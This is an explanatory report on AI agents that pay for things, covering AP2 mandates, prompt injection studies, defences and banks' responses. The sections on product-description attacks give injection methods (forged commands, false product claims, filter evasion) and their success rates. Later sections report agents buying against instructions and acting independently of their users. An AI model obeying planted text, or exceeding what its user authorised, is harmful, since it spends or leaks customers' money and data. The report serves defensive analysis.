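| Closed Checkout Mandate | Customer or agent's supplier; the agent if the customer is absent | One exact checkout | Merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | Customer or agent's supplier | Limits such as payee, amount and date | Credential provider, and the card network if involved |
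| Closed Payment Mandate | Customer or agent's supplier; the agent if the customer is absent | Payee, amount, payment method and the checkout they belong to | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |

AP2 lets the company that supplies the agent sign a mandate in place of the customer, provided that the company has obtained the customer's consent and that whoever checks the mandate trusts the company. The merchant then relies on the company's assurance that the customer consented, rather than on a signature from a key that the customer holds.

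Together, these signatures stop several kinds of fraud. A thief who steals the planer's Payment Mandate can't attach it to a television, because the hash won't match. A merchant can't raise the price after the owner has approved it.

### Limits in place of immunity

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and tells implementers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. If an injection leads the agent to a bad product, AP2 relies on the mandate's limits to keep the worst-case harm "strictly bounded".

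AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the payee, the amount, the payment method, the date and how often the agent may pay. Suppose the owner lets the agent buy sandpaper every month. If n is the maximum number of payments, m the maximum for each and B the total budget, the most the firm can lose under that mandate is:

loss ≤ the smaller of n × m and B

If a mandate allows 12 payments of up to £100 each and sets a budget of £1,000, the worst-case loss is £1,000. But the number of payments and the budget are both optional. A mandate that allows payments on demand and omits both has no limit on the total, even though each payment is limited to £100.

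The bound also depends on tracking each mandate's use and reading amounts in the right units. AP2 forbids the agent to use an open mandate for a second checkout until it has a receipt rejecting the first. An agent under an attacker's control may ignore that rule, and the security guidance permits payment companies to reject overlapping mandates but does not require it. The amount limit is supposed to be a whole number of pennies or cents, but one of AP2's examples gives the maximum as 100.50. A program that read 20,000 cents as 20,000 dollars would allow a payment 100 times too large.

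Researchers disagree about whether AP2 enforces limits on the payee. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) lists 14 flaws in AP2 v0.2.0 and attributes three of them to the specification, including unenforced payee limits. However, if a mandate has a list of allowed payees, the specification requires the payee to be on it and calls for the credential provider to check. It does not require every open mandate to have a list.

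Louck and colleagues found both situations in Google's sample code. The sample agent for absent customers fills in allowed payees and an amount range. The one for customers who are present leaves these limits empty, and the accompanying software treats an empty list as no violation. This is partly justified because a customer who is present approves the exact payee and amount, but it leaves the customer's own reading as the only check on a bad cart before payment.

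### Ten searches for basketball shoes

In January 2026, *Whispers of Wealth* reported what appear to be the first published prompt injection attacks on an AP2 agent. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and had to find outdoor basketball shoes. Researchers ran ten trials without an attack, ten with instructions hidden in a product description, and ten in which a dishonest user typed instructions to the agent.

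The planted product ranked first in all ten trials with hidden instructions and in none without them. In six of the ten, its ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. The dishonest user got another customer's data in two of ten trials, and in three more the agent took some of the steps needed to fetch it.

With so few trials, the ranking attack's ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 72% or more, and the leak's two out of ten with anything from about 6% to 51%. The ranking attack plainly works on this model, but the leak result establishes little more than that the leak can happen. The study counted the ranking attack as a success once the product topped the list, and didn't measure how many customers would then have approved the purchase.

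### Three attacks through a product description

Louck and colleagues ran a larger study in September on the unaltered sample code for AP2 v0.2. They assumed an honest customer and a dishonest merchant who controls the text of its own listings, and they tested three attacks:

- Vault Whisper gets the agent to look up somebody else's payment methods.
- Branded Whisper changes the cart, for instance by adding an item, raising a price or redirecting the payment.
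- Selection Whisper uses a false claim about a product to steer the agent towards a dearer one.

| Attack | Model | Successes | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) | 79% to 96% |
| Branded Whisper | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) | 42% to 69% |
| Selection Whisper | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) | 63% to 81% |

The sample agents use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default. Selection Whisper worked 23.3% of the time on that model, and upgrading to its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, would have made the attack about three times as likely to succeed.

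The first two rates come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the wording of the attacks. Vault Whisper's rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and Branded Whisper's from 14% to 34% and then 56%, with no change to the model. A merchant with time to experiment could make similar progress.

A successful Vault Whisper attack reveals a description of the victim's card, such as its brand and last four digits. That isn't enough to pay with, but it could help an impostor. The mandates can't prevent this leak because the agent looks up payment methods before there is a cart to sign for. Google accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug, and the attack still worked on the sample code when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

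### Why a false fact is harder to refuse than a command

Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper both depend on commands. A product description has no legitimate reason to tell an agent to look up a stranger's card, so developers can train a model to treat such commands as suspicious. Selection Whisper contains no command. For example, a merchant might list one planer at £320 and another at £390, and claim in the description that the more expensive model replaces the cheaper one, which has been discontinued. Genuine listings often contain such statements, and an agent that ignored them all would keep trying to buy out-of-stock items.

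If the agent believes the claim and chooses the £390 planer, every later check passes:

- The merchant really does sell that planer at £390, and signs a checkout that says so.
- The trusted surface shows the owner the correct product and price.
- The hashes match, the payee is the right merchant, and £390 is below the £400 limit.

The false statement was in the product description, not the signed record, and the mandates don't record why the agent preferred one planer to the other. The owner has overpaid by £70 but has a working planer, so AP2's promise of a bounded loss still holds. But the merchant could do the same to thousands of customers, and few of them would have any reason to complain.

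Louck and colleagues tried the false claim on 17 versions of Google's models, and it succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time. It succeeded in 41.1% of trials on GPT-5.5 and 1.2% on Claude Opus 5. Larger models were not reliably safer. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack succeeded 61.9% of the time with a higher limit on reply length. With the original limit, it had appeared to fail every time because the replies were cut off before they named a product.

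Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a command to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios (about 8%) and acted on a false claim in 9 of 32 (about 28%). The comparison is rough because the two sets of scenarios differed, which may explain part of the gap.

Opus 5 resisted by treating the claim as something to verify. It declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, suggested a third option, or checked availability with the merchant. Checking with the merchant would help only if the answer came from a source that whoever made the false claim didn't control. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails with forged approvals posed the same problem.

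The weakness also exists outside AP2. In two unrelated systems for running agents, the false claim changed the agents' choice in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials, and the agents never made that choice without it. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when it was pasted into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it read the same claim on a web page it had fetched. The filter seems to have screened the user's messages but not fetched pages, which is where a merchant's text normally arrives. On the premium version, the attack worked in 11 of 13 trials, and in one of the two refusals the model correctly identified it as a prompt injection.

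The experiments involved no human subjects, so the rates describe what the agents did, not how often a customer would have noticed. For example, an owner who already knew the price of the cheaper planer might have noticed.

### What A-VIP can block

Louck and colleagues designed a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection), which has a different control for each attack. Its main controls are ordinary program code, like the external policy checks described earlier.

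A-VIP defends against Vault Whisper by taking the choice of account away from the agent. The agent can send only the current session number. The credential provider works out which customer is logged in and returns a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant. The agent can't ask for another customer's card because the request has no field for that customer's name. A simpler rule that made the credential provider refuse lookups for any other account would also stop the leak, but it wouldn't stop another merchant from reusing a token.

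A-VIP defends against Branded Whisper by comparing the cart with a saved snapshot of the listing that the customer saw. Each item must be in the snapshot at the same price. The quantity can't exceed what the customer asked for, the total must equal the sum of the items, and the money must go to the merchant that displayed the product. Tax and delivery can appear as separate lines if the customer saw or authorised them.

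These comparisons caught all seven kinds of altered cart in the tests and blocked no genuine ones. Rewording an attack doesn't help against them, because they only check whether a detail, such as a price of £390, is in the snapshot. By contrast, A-VIP's secondary text filter wrongly flagged 12% of harmless text in one test, and models that could see its verdicts rewrote 79% of the Branded Whisper commands so that they passed. The comparisons depend on an accurate snapshot, which the shopping agent records. A developer would have to make sure that ordinary code writes it and that the language model can't change it.

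AP2's own limits would have stopped some of the altered carts. Louck and colleagues applied the limits from the sample agent for absent customers to a set of successful attacks. The list of allowed payees rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a maximum equal to the requested price rejected all 534 inflated ones. Neither limit caught any of the 597 unwanted extra items, because the totals hadn't changed. To catch those, A-VIP had to compare the items with the snapshot.

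Selection Whisper is the one attack A-VIP cannot block. All 68 carts from successful attacks correctly passed its comparisons, because each contained a real product at its displayed price. The only remaining sign of the attack is the extra cost. If the customer hasn't set a budget, A-VIP works out the cheapest product that meets the request and asks the customer to confirm anything more expensive, as it did for all 68 carts.

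A-VIP's protection comes with some unnecessary questions. In 24 honest requests where the more expensive product was the right one, it interrupted all 16 customers who had given no budget and none of the 8 who had. Louck and colleagues write that stating a budget removes the interruptions without reducing coverage, but this holds only if the budget is tight. Under the rule as they describe it, an owner who had authorised up to £400 would not be asked about the £390 planer or told that the £320 one was available. Elsewhere they say that purchases under a generous budget still go to the confirmation step, so the paper isn't consistent on this point.

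The confirmation step also does not trigger if the promoted product costs no more than the cheapest alternative, or if the merchant bundles an accessory into a single listed product. Customers who approve every question without reading it get no benefit from the step.

### 48 threats around the signatures

Misleading product text is only one way to misuse valid mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to AP2 v0.2 and groups them by what each one corrupts.

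| What the attacker corrupts | Threats | Rated high | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's understanding of the task | 10 | 2 | A merchant's text leads the agent to draft the wrong mandate |
| Signing authority | 9 | 1 | A shared service obeys a caller that has no right to use it |
| Software and directories that others trust | 13 | 3 | A new release weakens the agent's instructions |
| The state of the transaction | 9 | 1 | Unsigned risk data sways a fraud decision |
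| Records of who was responsible | 7 | 1 | A wallet provider mixes up data belonging to different shops |

Only ten of the 48 involve manipulating what the agent understands, so the other 38 would remain even if the model resisted every injection.

One demonstration targets the limits in the mandate. A user asks an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50 while the user is away. A second component of the agent is supposed to compare the draft mandate with that request, but a recent update changed its instructions so that it accepts deviations that seem justified. The merchant then claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent copies the range into the open mandate and leaves out the list of payees. The user sees the higher ceiling on the trusted surface, accepts the explanation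 and approves the mandate. Later the merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

The payment stays within the limit that the user signed. AP2 can bound the damage only if the limits are right, but the shopping agent drafts them, and AP2 regards that agent as a potential attacker. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, state plainly when a mandate doesn't restrict the payee, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit. To make that last check, the trusted surface needs to get the user's $50 limit directly from the user, because the agent could report it as $80.

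In another demonstration, merchants and the credential provider on a payments platform share a set of software tools. A dishonest merchant registers a tool whose name resembles that of the genuine quotation tool, and some agents call it by mistake. The fake tool returns correct prices, so nobody notices, but each call reveals a live transaction number. The merchant then uses that number to request operations reserved for the credential provider. The provider accepts the request because it arrives through a legitimate channel. The remedy is to tie each tool name to one server and make every caller sign its requests.

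The researchers had no public AP2 deployment available, so they ran the attacks on their own testbed. Their work shows that the attacks are possible, but not how often criminals would find a real shop with a vulnerable setup.

The "high" ratings need some care too. The score averages a conventional measure of severity with a measure of how much the attack depends on agent-like features such as planning and memory, then reduces the result by 3% because the exploits are only demonstrations. Anything from 7.0 to 8.9 is high. For text that misleads an agent before signing, the calculation is:

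(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

Reusing a valid mandate has a higher conventional severity than the misleading text, at 8.9, but scores only 4.0 on agent-like features in the simplest setup. Its overall score of 6.3 makes it a medium threat, so a bank that fixed only the eight high-rated threats would leave it for later.

### What the card networks' schemes record

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent scheme produces a signed record of what the customer authorised. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes it as complementary to AP2. AP2 standardises how a customer's consent is defined and passed on, and Verifiable Intent standardises how that consent is represented and verified as evidence. Louck and colleagues note that evidence helps to settle a dispute after the purchase but does not prevent the purchase itself. The evidence also leaves open who bears the loss.

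The two approaches may converge. The FIDO Alliance is using contributions from Google and Mastercard as the starting point for its own specifications, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is writing them.

EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, has proposed a shared service instead of a record that travels only with the agent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that companies involved in a payment could use the service to register what the customer authorised and retrieve it before, during or after the transaction. EMVCo may also develop ways to identify agents and a signal that marks payments made by agents. A customer's bank could then compare a card payment with the customer's instructions, which banks can't routinely do today.

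How useful that comparison is depends on how detailed the instructions are. If the owner had authorised "one planer, up to £400", the bank would find that the £390 purchase complied. If the owner had asked for the cheapest suitable planer, the bank would also need to know that a £320 one was in stock.

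## How can an approval be tied to the right person and the exact payment?

A bank can compare a payment with the customer's instructions only if it knows that the instructions came from the customer. When the joinery firm's owner approves the timber merchant's £900 invoice, the bank needs an approval that nobody else could have produced and that nobody can reuse for another amount or payee. Common approval methods differ in how well they meet these two requirements.

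| Method | Can an attacker imitate it or pass it on? | Does it identify the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes, anyone who learns it can type it | No |
| One-time code | Yes, if the customer reads it out or types it into a fake site | Only if the bank ties the code to one payment |
| Approval prompt in an app | Yes, a caller can talk the customer into tapping "approve" | Only if the prompt shows the payment and the bank ties the approval to it |
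| Voice or face check by the bank | Yes, with a good enough fake | No |
| Passkey | Not with a copied voice or a fake site | Not in an ordinary login |
| Passkey with Secure Payment Confirmation | Not with a copied voice; the bank must check which site asked | Yes: payee, amount and card |

### Codes that work for whoever types them

A one-time code is a short, single-use code that the bank sends to the customer or an app generates. Someone guessing a six-digit code has one chance in a million per attempt, so fraudsters get the customer to hand it over. If the customer types the code into a site that looks like the bank's, a fraudster can enter it on the real site before it expires. The bank receives the correct code and can't tell who typed it.

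A fraudster may also obtain texted codes by persuading the phone company to move the owner's number to another SIM card. Guidance from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, titled *Future Proof Access*, recommends replacing texted codes on financial accounts with security keys or similar cryptographic tools. Emailed codes are only as safe as the mailbox. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) showed that AI agents with access to a customer's mailbox can obtain emailed codes meant to prove the customer's approval.

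Language models also make it cheaper to trick people into giving up codes. Help Net Security's *Financial groups lay out a plan to fight AI identity attacks* (2026) cites an estimate that automation cuts the cost of phishing by more than 95% without making it less successful. At that cost, fraudsters may find it worthwhile to target even a three-person joinery firm.

### How a passkey proves who is there

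A passkey is a cryptographic key that works only with the service it was made for. It replaces the secret that a customer types with a calculation that the customer's device performs:

1. When the owner sets up the passkey, the phone creates two linked keys. The bank stores the public key. The private key stays on the phone or syncs between the owner's devices.
2. At each login, the bank sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
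3. The browser adds the address of the website that is asking for the signature.
4. The owner unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, face or PIN, which the device checks itself.
5. The device signs the challenge and the address together, and the bank verifies the result with the public key.

In simplified form:

signature = Sign(private key, challenge, web address)

The public key is enough to check a signature but not to make one. A recording of the owner's voice doesn't help a fraudster make a signature, because the calculation doesn't use sound. A face can unlock the key in step 4, but a fraudster with a convincing fake of the owner's face would still need a device that holds the key.

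The browser won't use the bank's passkey on a fake site because the address is wrong, even if the fraudster has fetched a genuine challenge from the bank and passed it on. Unlike a one-time code, the passkey therefore protects customers from this attack even if they don't notice that the site is fake.

Jeremy Grant, who coordinates the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, told a policy forum that "one thing deepfakes can't spoof yet at least is public key cryptography", according to Biometric Update's *Passkeys offer potential solution to increased deepfake attacks on financial services*. The "yet" is sensible because the argument assumes that nobody can break the signature scheme.

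The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Help me Obi-Wan Kenobi, you’re my only hope!* contrasts systems that predict whether someone is who they claim to be with private keys, which give a definite answer. A signature is either valid or invalid, so the bank has no threshold to set and no trade-off between accepting voice clones and refusing customers with a cold. But a valid signature shows only that the key was used, and an employee who knows the PIN to the owner's phone can use it.

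An ordinary passkey login also doesn't tie the approval to a particular payment. The signature covers a random number and a web address, but not the amount (£900) or the payee (a timber merchant).

### A code that fits only one payment

Dynamic linking ties an approval to a specific amount and payee. Under the European payment rules, which Britain carried into its own law, the customer must see both, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes.

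One way to do this uses a secret key, K, that the bank shares with the owner's app or card reader. The bank sends a fresh number, N, and the app calculates:

code = F(K, amount, payee, N)

F is a function whose result changes unpredictably when any input changes. Suppose N is 48213 and the app produces the code 731604 for £900 to the timber merchant's account. The bank does the same calculation for whatever payment order it receives. The codes below are invented.

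| Payment order the bank receives | Code the bank expects | Code from the owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £900 to the timber merchant, N = 48213 | 731604 | 731604 | Accepted |
| £9,000 to the timber merchant, N = 48213 | 118359 | 731604 | Refused |
| £900 to another account, N = 48213 | 205917 | 731604 | Refused |
| The first payment submitted again, N = 59077 | 664280 | 731604 | Refused |

The last row shows why the fresh number is needed. Without it, a thief or a faulty program could submit the same approval twice, and both orders would carry the correct amount and payee. With six digits, an altered payment would match by chance about once in a million tries. A digital signature is so much longer that the chance of a match is negligible.

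A fraudster can still trick the owner into reading out a linked code, but that code only authorises the £900 payment to the timber merchant. To steal the money, the fraudster needs the owner to approve a payment to a different account, which the screen would show.

A bank can also tie a texted code to a specific payment by storing the payment details with the code and naming the amount and payee in the message. This depends on the account owner reading the whole message, and many people look only for the digits.

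### Paying the same invoice in a browser

Secure Payment Confirmation combines a passkey with dynamic linking for payments on websites. W3C, the organisation that develops web standards, designed it partly with European law in mind. W3C (2023) presented it as a way to make strong customer authentication less burdensome and to produce cryptographic evidence of consent.

Suppose the timber merchant lets customers pay invoices by card on its website, and the owner already has a passkey with the bank that issued the firm's card. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) sets out a sequence like this:

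1. The owner enters the card details and clicks to pay £900. The merchant contacts the bank, which sends back a fresh challenge and the identifiers of the owner's passkeys.
2. The merchant's page passes these to the browser, along with the payee, the amount and a description of the card.
3. The browser displays the payment in a form that code on the merchant's page can't alter.
4. The owner agrees and unlocks the passkey. The device signs the challenge and the payment details together.
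5. The merchant forwards the signed record to the bank, which verifies the signature and compares the challenge, website, payee, total and card with what it expected.

The comparison in step 5 is essential because the merchant supplies the details that the browser shows. W3C gives the example of a merchant that tells the bank it is charging $100 but has the browser display $1. The customer's signature then covers $1, and a bank that compares the two figures will refuse the payment. In an ordinary online card payment, the bank has to trust that the merchant showed the right amount, and the customer may not discover the difference until they see a statement.

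A bank could instead write the payment details into the challenge of an ordinary passkey. W3C objects that the challenge is meant to stop replays, that every bank would invent its own format, and that the browser would not have to display the contents. The third objection is the most serious, because a signature over "£900" is poor evidence of consent if the owner never saw the figure.

To let merchants run this check, W3C gave up one of the passkey's usual protections. Normally, only the bank's own site can ask for a signature from its passkey. For this check, other sites can ask too, if the bank allowed it when the owner created the passkey. The browser still records which site asked, but it no longer blocks unfamiliar sites, so the bank has to do that instead.

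W3C describes how a dishonest shop could use the signature from a payment to log in to the bank as the customer. The shop submits the signature to the bank's login page, and the attack works if the bank checks only that the signature is genuine. The signed record has a label marking it as a payment, so a bank that checks the label will refuse the login. Banks can also keep separate passkeys for logins and payments.

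The design fits card payments better than the bank transfer in the original £900 example. The signed record has fields for the payee's name and web address but none for the receiving account number, which is what an invoice fraudster changes. To use the standard for transfers, a bank would have to display the account number as part of the payee's name, or tie it to the challenge in its own records.

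Secure Payment Confirmation is also still a draft. It first reached W3C's "candidate" stage in 2023, and the July 2026 version can't advance until there are two independent browser implementations that work together. When a customer's browser doesn't support it, the merchant must use older checks. Banks therefore can't retire one-time codes yet, and fraudsters can look for customers who still depend on them.

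### Getting the wrong person's key on file

A passkey is only as reliable as the identity check that precedes it, and W3C's example of registration relies on a weak one. The bank confirms the customer's identity by "traditional means", such as a texted code, and then invites the customer to create a passkey. A fraudster who tricks the customer into revealing that code could register their own passkey on a different phone, and the passkey's resistance to phishing would not protect the customer.

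Passkeys also don't remove the weakness of account recovery by selfie or phone call. ISACA advises organisations to design key recovery before they introduce the keys, because lost keys are the most common source of trouble in adopting them. For a bank, that means deciding in advance what evidence it will accept in place of a lost passkey.

Syncing passkeys reduces the number of recoveries, since an owner whose phone breaks can still use a tablet. It also puts the private key on more devices and makes the account that syncs it a target. W3C notes concerns that a synced passkey alone may not meet some regulators' requirement to prove possession of a device.

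Secure Payment Confirmation adds a browser-bound key, a second key pair whose private half stays on one device. This key signs the same payment details as the passkey, and the bank checks both signatures. When someone uses the passkey on a new laptop, the browser creates a new browser-bound key, so the bank can tell that the device is unfamiliar. The bank still has to find out some other way whether the laptop belongs to the passkey's owner or a thief, and a texted code would bring back the weakness that the passkey removed.

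### What the owner sees before approving

Even when the right person holds the right key, the approval is reliable only if the screen shows the payment being signed. The browser's protected display guards against a malicious website, but not against malware that controls the browser or the phone. Such malware could display a payment of £900 to the timber merchant while sending a different payment to be signed. A separate device with its own screen makes this harder, because the attacker has to control both devices.

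W3C also defines a mode for automated tests in which the browser skips the display and acts as though the user had accepted. Browsers should allow it only in a test environment, because otherwise the owner could unlock a passkey without having seen the payment.

An accurate display may not help if the invoice carries a fraudster's account number. The bank's app correctly shows that number, and an owner who doesn't know the merchant's number by heart approves it. Dynamic linking then ensures that the full £900 reaches the fraudster's account. Only a check against something outside the invoice, such as a call-back, is likely to catch the error.

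Some customers approve a fraudulent payment knowing exactly which account they are paying. The bank impersonators whom Benda describes also persuade customers to move their money to a "safe account". Fraudsters tell some victims to lie about the purpose of the payment, or to distrust the bank employee who is trying to help. More detail on the approval screen will do little to protect someone who believes the bank asked for the transfer. The American Bankers Association trains bank staff to interrupt the fraudster's story by talking patiently with the customer.

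### What American banks asked for in 2026

Early in 2026, an American working group published two papers on AI attacks against identity checks, and both favour passkeys. The American Bankers Association and the Better Identity Coalition led the group within the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes the council as the industry-led half of a public-private partnership. Grant and his colleague Zack Martin, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, report that the work took 18 months and involved more than 130 experts, including federal and state regulators.

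The papers are not neutral, even though regulators were involved. The bankers' association represents banks of all sizes. The Better Identity Coalition (2025) describes itself as 21 companies from several sectors, including financial services, and it co-hosts an annual policy forum with the FIDO Alliance, which promotes passkeys. Many of the proposals would have public agencies build or pay for identity services that banks could use.

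The first paper, *Mitigating AI-Powered Attacks Against Identity and Authentication*, is for financial institutions. It identifies ten attack routes, which Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition partners on gen-AI fraud threat mitigation guidance* groups under three headings: impersonation with deepfakes, the creation of synthetic identities, and AI agents that attack on a criminal's behalf. The ten include:

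- deepfakes that target identity verification systems
- phishing campaigns written by AI
- synthetic identities
- deepfakes used live, during a call or meeting
- AI agents that take over accounts

There is less evidence for the third heading than for the other two. At the policy forum, John Carlson of the bankers' association said he expected most of the growth in agent attacks to come once agents are more widely used.

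The paper recommends combining several controls rather than relying on one. Speakers at the forum treated liveness detection, multi-factor authentication and layered fraud checks as the minimum, with passkeys and digital credentials as newer additions. The paper's maturity model sets out steps for institutions at different levels of sophistication. This helps small banks, which often lack the staff to judge a deepfake detector but can buy a login system that supports passkeys.

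The companion paper makes 20 proposals to policymakers, in four groups. The main ones, as Help Net Security reports them, are:

| Area | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Identity proofing | A Treasury-led task force on digital credentials; mobile driving licences; grants to states; a digital passport option; wider access to Social Security number checks; identity checks by the tax authority, State Department and Postal Service; updated NIST guidance on biometrics and liveness |
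| Authentication | Encouragement from regulators to use passkeys and security keys for staff and customers; no new restrictions on using data analytics to detect fraud |
| International work | Cooperation with the EU and others on digital wallets and standards |
| Public education | Campaigns about deepfakes and about passkeys |

A mobile driving licence is a digital licence held on a phone that uses the same kind of cryptography as a passkey. A bank could use one to check a new customer without judging a photograph of a plastic card. The Social Security service lets a company check a customer's details against the government's records. Only some credit-related financial services can use it now, and the paper proposes extending it to account opening in general.

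Grant singled out four proposals, none of them about logging in, as having the widest effect: the state grants, access to the Social Security service, faster NIST guidance on liveness, and a task force to monitor AI-driven identity threats. The first three would help banks establish who a customer is, which they must do before a passkey can protect the right person.

The case for better credentials doesn't seem to depend on AI. In 2021, before convincing deepfakes became easy to make, 42% of the suspicious activity reports that American financial institutions filed involved compromised identity or authentication, according to a figure quoted by Help Net Security. Stolen passwords and weak identity checks were already a large problem, and passkeys would have helped with some of it. It is harder to say how much they help in practice, because Grant argues from how the technology works, not from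 a measured fall in fraud at banks that adopted it.

Grant and Martin argue that banks hesitate to adopt passkeys and mobile licences because regulators haven't made clear that these satisfy existing rules. The Treasury has since promised guidance on using digital credentials to identify new customers. Customers need some persuading too. Grant told Help Net Security that some people think giving up passwords makes them less safe, after being told for decades to choose strong ones.

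## Who answers for a payment when the customer's AI agent holds the credentials?

Some customers now give an AI agent their banking password, so the bank can no longer assume that a correct login comes from the customer. Suppose the joinery firm's owner, tired of approving invoices, gives the firm's username and password to a general-purpose assistant. The assistant, which runs on its developer's servers, logs in to the bank's website and pays the timber merchant £900.

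### What a bank sees when an agent logs in

When a customer's AI agent logs in to the bank, the password is correct. If the bank also asks for a one-time code, the customer can pass it on, or the agent may be able to read it in the customer's mailbox. The login may still look suspicious because the device is new, the connection comes from a data centre and the clicks are faster than a person's. A login by a thief with a stolen password could look much the same. Сизов (2026) warns in the Ukrainian news report *Bank of America* that a bank may mistake a customer's agent for a thief and lock the customer out.

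The bank also has no record of what the owner asked for. If the owner typed only "show me what we owe" and the agent overstepped, the bank would receive the same £900 order as if the owner had typed "pay the timber merchant". A bank executive told Axios that the bank struggles to tell agents apart and to know whether a customer authorised a particular one (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Two industry leaders said that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

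Delegated access avoids some of these problems. It commonly uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a customer without receiving the password. The customer logs in on the bank's own page and chooses what the agent may do. The bank then issues an access token, a piece of data that the agent presents with each request.

| | Shared password | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|
| Which program is acting? | The bank has to guess | The token identifies the program |
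| What can it do? | Almost anything the owner can do, including adding payees | Only what the owner approved, such as viewing balances |
| How does the owner stop it? | By changing the password | By cancelling the token |
| What did the owner ask for this time? | The bank has no record | The bank usually has no record |

The last row shows the weak point of ordinary delegated access. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using a token that the customer approved weeks earlier. The retailer sees a valid token but not the instruction, which stays with the agent's provider.

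### The banks' warnings in autumn 2026

On 22 September, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia published principles for shopping agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks said customers were keen on the technology but it was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Their concerns included agents that type customers' card details directly into websites and agents that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks want agents to disclose their involvement in a transaction.

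In October, several American banks went from warning about AI agents to restricting them. JPMorgan Chase said on an earnings call that it would block outside agents from client accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, although customers can still share read-only data through certain open-banking providers. Bank of America said it would limit agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It also wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

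Mills then reported on 22 October that major American banks had found unauthorised agents inside customer accounts. In most of these cases, "unauthorised" meant that the bank had not approved the access, although the customer had given the agent a password. Unnamed sources also claimed that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, and EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the reported detections.

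A few days later, Bank of America emailed customers asking them not to share their usernames and passwords with AI agents. Keverenge (2026), in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*, quotes the bank's warning that customers who do are "responsible for activity resulting from that access", but adds that the email doesn't override federal protection against unauthorised transfers. Beliūnas (2026), in the newsletter article *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, says that Wells Fargo planned to go further and treat an agent's actions as the customer's own from 24 November.

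### Are the banks protecting customers or deposits?

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Agents could move idle money from current accounts paying almost nothing to accounts paying 3% or more, for millions of customers who would never have bothered to do it themselves. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, according to 张's *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了*, a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined annual profit after tax.

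In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, payments specialist Hawkins says that banks underestimate their customers' ability to move assets to new services. Coinbase and Robinhood already let agents manage investments. Crone, another specialist, notes that banks already give open-banking access to data aggregators such as Plaid, and argues that they should extend the same infrastructure to agents. An agent with its own token would then not need the customer's password.

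The price of such access is in dispute. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is preparing a new open-banking rule. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on what the rule says about fees. If access is expensive, some developers may keep asking customers for their passwords.

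A bank that can't distinguish an agent from a thief has good reason to refuse the login, even if it also has commercial reasons. According to the 张 article, regulators privately welcomed the blocks. But security doesn't explain a permanent ban on agents that identify themselves and accept limits. Beliūnas reports that the big banks are building their own agents and negotiating to sell access to others. A bank's own agent can also follow hidden instructions, as bunq's did, although the bank can restrict its tools and would find it harder to blame the customer.

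### Britain: too authorised, and not clearly a deception

RUSI uses its example of an agent misled by hidden text in an invoice to show how a victim could be covered by neither of Britain's two refund regimes. The joinery firm would be in the same position if hidden text led its invoice agent to send £900 to a thief.

The first regime covers unauthorised payments, which the bank normally has to refund promptly. Because consent can cover a series of payments, the bank can argue that the owner authorised this one by putting the agent in charge of invoices. The owner can reply that the agent had permission to pay suppliers, not whoever had tampered with an invoice. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified account numbers from wider authority to choose recipients. It notes that the rules don't settle which one a customer grants when setting up an agent.

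The owner would have a stronger case if the firm had recorded a narrow permission that the bank could see, and a weaker one if the agent had used the owner's password. The Payment Services Regulations require customers to take reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe. With some exceptions, customers who break that duty intentionally or through gross negligence bear the whole loss from an unauthorised payment.

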